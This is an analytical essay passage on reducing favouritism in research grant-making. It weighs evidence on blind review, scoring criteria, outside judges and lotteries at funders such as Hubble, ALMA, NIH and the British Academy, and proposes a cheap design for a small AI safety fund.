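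But only one of the five later rounds was fully blind. Women did slightly better than men in that round, but *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that men did better again in the next three. Over the four fully blind rounds, men's success rate was proportionally 9% higher than women's, compared with 13% in the four partly blind rounds before. The European telescope XMM-Newton had a gap of about 10% without hiding anyone's name. Blind review therefore seems to have had only a modest effect on the gender gap.

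Hiding applicants' names may have done much more for newcomers, who are less likely to have ties. In Hubble's first three fully blind rounds, 30% of winning proposals came from scientists who had never led a successful one, up from around 5% in the previous decade (Berkowitz, 2021, *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*). An Australian trial with research facilities also found that hiding names helped early-career applicants of either gender (Women in STEM Ambassador, *Anonymisation for equity and diversity in Australian research*). At ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, scientists who had applied in every round lost much of their advantage, but first-time applicants still ranked below average. ALMA changed its reviewers at the same time, so Carpenter and Corvillón can't tell which change was responsible (2026, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*).

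None of these results shows whether the newcomers did better science. The best evidence on quality comes from a neuroscience conference where reviewers judged two-page summaries of early work. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Hiding names cut the score gap between students and more senior applicants by over 60%, and the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by about 30%. Five years later, the papers that blind reviewers would have accepted had about as many citations as those the other reviewers would have accepted, and Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations.

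That average could hide a larger loss, because many papers would have got in either way. If three quarters of the accepted papers were the same, an average difference of five citations overall would mean an average difference of 20 among the rest. The conference also accepted about 60% of submissions, whereas a funder who backs one applicant in ten has to make finer distinctions.

Blind review doesn't remove advantages that are already in the proposal. The Gates Foundation hides applicants' identities in a programme of $100,000 grants for unusual ideas in global health. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied 6,794 proposals to the programme from US researchers. Reviewers were still about 20% less likely to give their top rating to a woman's proposal than to a man's. Topics and publication records didn't explain the gap, but wording accounted for more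 than half of it. Women used more words specific to their topic, and reviewers preferred broader terms. Yet proposals with broader terms led to worse results, and women who won grants did at least as well afterwards as men who won. *Does double-blind peer review effectively correct for gender disparities in research funding?* also found small gender differences in over 2,000 blind applications to a Danish foundation.

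Recognition is a bigger problem for a small AI safety funder. In NIH's experiment, Nakamura and colleagues found that about one reviewer in five could still name the applicant or research group after a contractor had removed the identifying details. If reviewers recognise applicants independently at that rate, about half of all applications with three reviewers will have at least one who knows whose it is. Reviewers who recognise an applicant are presumably also the most likely to have a tie to them, so blinding is least effective with the reviewers a funder most needs to blind. Removing the details also took staff two to eight hours per application, plus two to four hours of checking, which would come to between 800 and 2,400 hours for 200 applications.

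Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, add that blind review favours people who write well but may not do the work well, and that it ignores applicants' past performance. Losing that information is serious when a funder is paying for the person as much as the project.

Hubble's procedure avoids some of these problems. Applicants write the proposal without identifying themselves, so nobody has to redact it, and describe their expertise in a separate document. Reviewers rank the proposals before reading about the teams, and can still mark a proposal down afterwards. A NASA manager told Berkowitz that this kind of review had helped even in ice research, a small field where reviewers often know the applicants. Women led about half of the 11 projects chosen in that field's first blind round, compared with four of 16 the year before,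 but with so few projects the difference could easily be due to chance. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) similarly warns that two rounds of another NASA programme can't separate the effect of blinding from changes in who applied or how much money was available.

### Written criteria

The former head of the Center for AI Policy wanted AI safety funders to use published scoring sheets. These address favouritism because judges must explain a high score, and unequal access because outsiders can see what the funder wants. They also work when everyone knows everyone. The criteria take a few days to write and only need to be written once, and filling in a score sheet takes minutes.

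Some evidence suggests that clear instructions make scoring more consistent. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* (Bendiscioli, 2019) describes an evaluation of a training video that explained what each NIH score meant. Both new and experienced reviewers used the scale better after watching it. But reviewers can use a scale consistently and still be wrong about which projects will succeed.

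Whether reviewers focus on the scientist or the proposal may matter more. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a comparison of two Canadian programmes. When reviewers focused on the scientist's leadership and productivity, 13.9% of men's applications and 9.2% of women's won funding. When they focused on the proposed science, the success rates did not differ significantly. Applicants chose which programme to enter, as Johnson and Kirk point out, so different kinds of people may have applied to each. The Australian Research Council considers both, giving the proposal 70% of the weight and the researcher 30%.

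A judge who likes an applicant can still score them generously on every criterion. At NIH, the gap between Black and white scientists was already present in the scores for individual criteria. NIH simplified two of those criteria in 2025, but this will probably do little to close the gap. A score sheet also leaves out whatever its designer didn't think of, such as a former colleague's warning that the applicant never finishes anything. A funder can lose less of this information by letting judges depart from the total score if they write down why.

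### Judges from other networks

In the earlier example, a second judge who made independent mistakes raised the number of hits from 6.5 to about 9.2, while one who always agreed with the first added nothing. Judges from outside the funder's circle should therefore help with both favouritism and shared blind spots, but studies of more varied panels have found smaller effects than the example suggests.

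Between 2001 and 2021, women's share of XMM-Newton's selection committee rose from about 15% to 25%, and their share of panel chairs from about 10% to 45%. Neither share was obviously correlated with women's success. At the Gates Foundation, only male reviewers gave women's proposals lower scores, but just 20 of the 132 reviewers were women.

ALMA made a bigger change by replacing about 150 panel members with about 1,000 reviewers from the teams applying, including students. Each reviewer ranks ten proposals. The overall pattern of rankings stayed much the same, with proposals from Europe and North America still doing best. The new reviewers belonged to the same field as the old ones and may have shared their opinions, so a larger panel isn't necessarily more independent.

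Judges from further away will know less. The Gates Foundation recruits reviewers from many fields, including business and government, and they may have preferred broad wording because they couldn't always follow the details. They would also have trouble judging a technical AI safety proposal. A small fund could limit the cost by paying one outside judge to read only the borderline applications. At an hour each, 20 applications would take half a week. ALMA's method costs the funder even less, because teams must review other proposals to have their own considered, but it means applicants judge their rivals. Reviewers rated 10% of the comments as low quality.

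### Lotteries among good applications

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that NIH reviewers only identify the good applications and that NIH then choose among them by lottery, because scores within the top 20% hardly predict results. Reviewers also disagree widely about the same proposal. At ALMA, about 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers in the same group of ten.

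A draw prevents favouritism among the applications that enter it, but not in deciding which ones enter. The earlier example shows how much this matters:

| How the funder picks 20 grants | Expected hits |
|---|---|
| Promising people she knows, then a draw among promising outsiders | 6.5 |
| A draw among everyone she finds promising | 5.7 |
| 12 people she knows, 8 promising outsiders | 5.3 |
| A draw among promising outsiders and everyone she knows | 3.5 |

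The first plan loses nothing because she can't tell the promising outsiders apart anyway. The second loses 0.8 hits because she doesn't use her better knowledge of some applicants, though it still beats favouring her friends. In the last plan, she lets friends she has doubts about into the draw, which does more damage than openly favouring some of them.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for unconventional projects, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation began testing one in 2017. The most informative results come from the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, its fellows have checked whether each application for a small research grant meets a quality threshold, and a draw has picked the winners from the roughly 60% that do. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and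 award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. Asian and British Asian researchers' share of awards rose from 11% to 17%.

But their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. If they had kept winning at the same rate relative to others, their share of awards would have reached about 16% anyway, so most of the change came from who applied rather than how the academy chose among them. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...*, 2025) compared the programme with two of the academy's fellowships and found that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian researchers. A rule meant to stop favouritism seems mainly to have reduced unequal access, perhaps because people who expected to lose under the old system thought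 they now had a chance.

A lottery saves judges from ranking good applications, but the extra applications take time to write and check. If the number of grants stays the same, a 70% rise in applications cuts the average applicant's chance by about 40%. Rejected applicants seem to accept the result more readily, according to the academy's chief executive in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). It isn't yet clear whether the research is better or worse, and the academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to find out.

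### The case against more procedure

Formal procedures can take a lot of researchers' time. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. Formal procedures can also be slow, and an AI safety researcher with another job offer may not wait for a committee to decide.

Committees may also make safer choices. Bendiscioli argues that reviewers with little money to give prefer projects likely to succeed, and that seeking consensus makes panels dismiss unusual ideas. NIH rejected Craig Venter's proposal to sequence a bacterium's genome with a new method that later became the most widely used. NIH and the National Science Foundation refused to fund the physicist Leon Cooper's work on neural networks, which the US Navy's research office then supported. These cases don't show how often panels are wrong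 about unusual proposals, because people tend to forget the ones that deserved rejection.

The US defence research agency DARPA works more like a trust-based funder. About 100 programme managers choose projects themselves, stay in close contact with the researchers and can stop work that is going badly. But each manager serves for at most four years and is personally responsible for the results. A small fund could copy these fixed terms without adding a committee, and so limit how long one person's friends can benefit.

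Applicants also learn to write what the criteria reward. Publishing the criteria makes this easier, and so do AI systems that can fit a proposal to them in minutes. The Gates Foundation had no detailed score sheet for applicants to imitate, but its reviewers still preferred wording that did not predict better results. A funder can partly protect herself by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as earlier work or a conversation with someone who supervised the applicant.

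These objections are strongest against long forms and consensus decisions, and much weaker against better record-keeping. Formal review also doesn't have to require consensus. In the Gates programme, each reviewer can give a top rating to one proposal out of about 100, which greatly raises its chance of funding whatever the other reviewers think.

### A cheap design for a small fund

A fund can ask applicants for two pages about the project, without names, and a separate page about themselves. Each judge scores the project pages first, then reads the personal page and scores the application again. This takes little extra work, and it is useful even if judges sometimes guess who wrote a proposal. If scores rise more for a judge's friends than for strangers with similar records, the fund knows that revealing identity helps friends, but not yet whether that advantage is justified.

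Each judge then rates her tie to every applicant, including those the fund rejects, as none, weak or strong. Judges needn't tell colleagues the details of a friendship. Judges with weak ties vote as usual. A judge with a strong tie writes down what she has seen of the applicant's work, including its faults, before hearing the others' opinions, and then leaves the decision to them. If all three judges have strong ties, an outside judge decides. To protect unusual projects, the fund can let one enthusiastic judge approve a project, as long as that judge has no strong tie to the applicant.

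For the 40 or so applications with a serious chance of funding, all three judges also forecast how likely the project is to reach a particular result within two years, such as releasing a working tool that another group uses. Someone with no tie to the applicant later checks whether it did. If the judges who know an applicant forecast more accurately than those who don't, the ties carry information. If they are also too optimistic about people they know, but not about others, that suggests favouritism. Large errors would show up fairly soon. If a judge gave 20 friends a 50% chance each and only five succeeded, the chance of a result that low through bad luck alone would be about one in 50.

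The fund should award the clearest cases directly and draw lots among the borderline ones, perhaps 15 applications for the last five grants. It should then follow up all 15. Because the draw decides who gets the money, any difference in later results larger than chance would produce shows what the grants achieved. The fund can also compare borderline applicants the judges knew with borderline outsiders. If those the judges knew keep doing worse, the judges set a lower bar for them. One round is much too small to show this, so several funds would need to use the same form and combine their results, or one fund would need to collect results for some years.

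The extra work is modest, at 50 hours a round, most of it after the grants have been paid. Recording ties takes each judge a minute per applicant, or ten hours in total, and forecasts take another ten hours at five minutes each. Following up 30 applicants for an hour each takes the remaining 30 hours. With grants of $43,000, increasing the hits from 5.3 to 6.5 would be worth about $195,000 at what the fund was paying per hit. The gain would be smaller if the judges were already fairly impartial, but the fund can't know that without the records.
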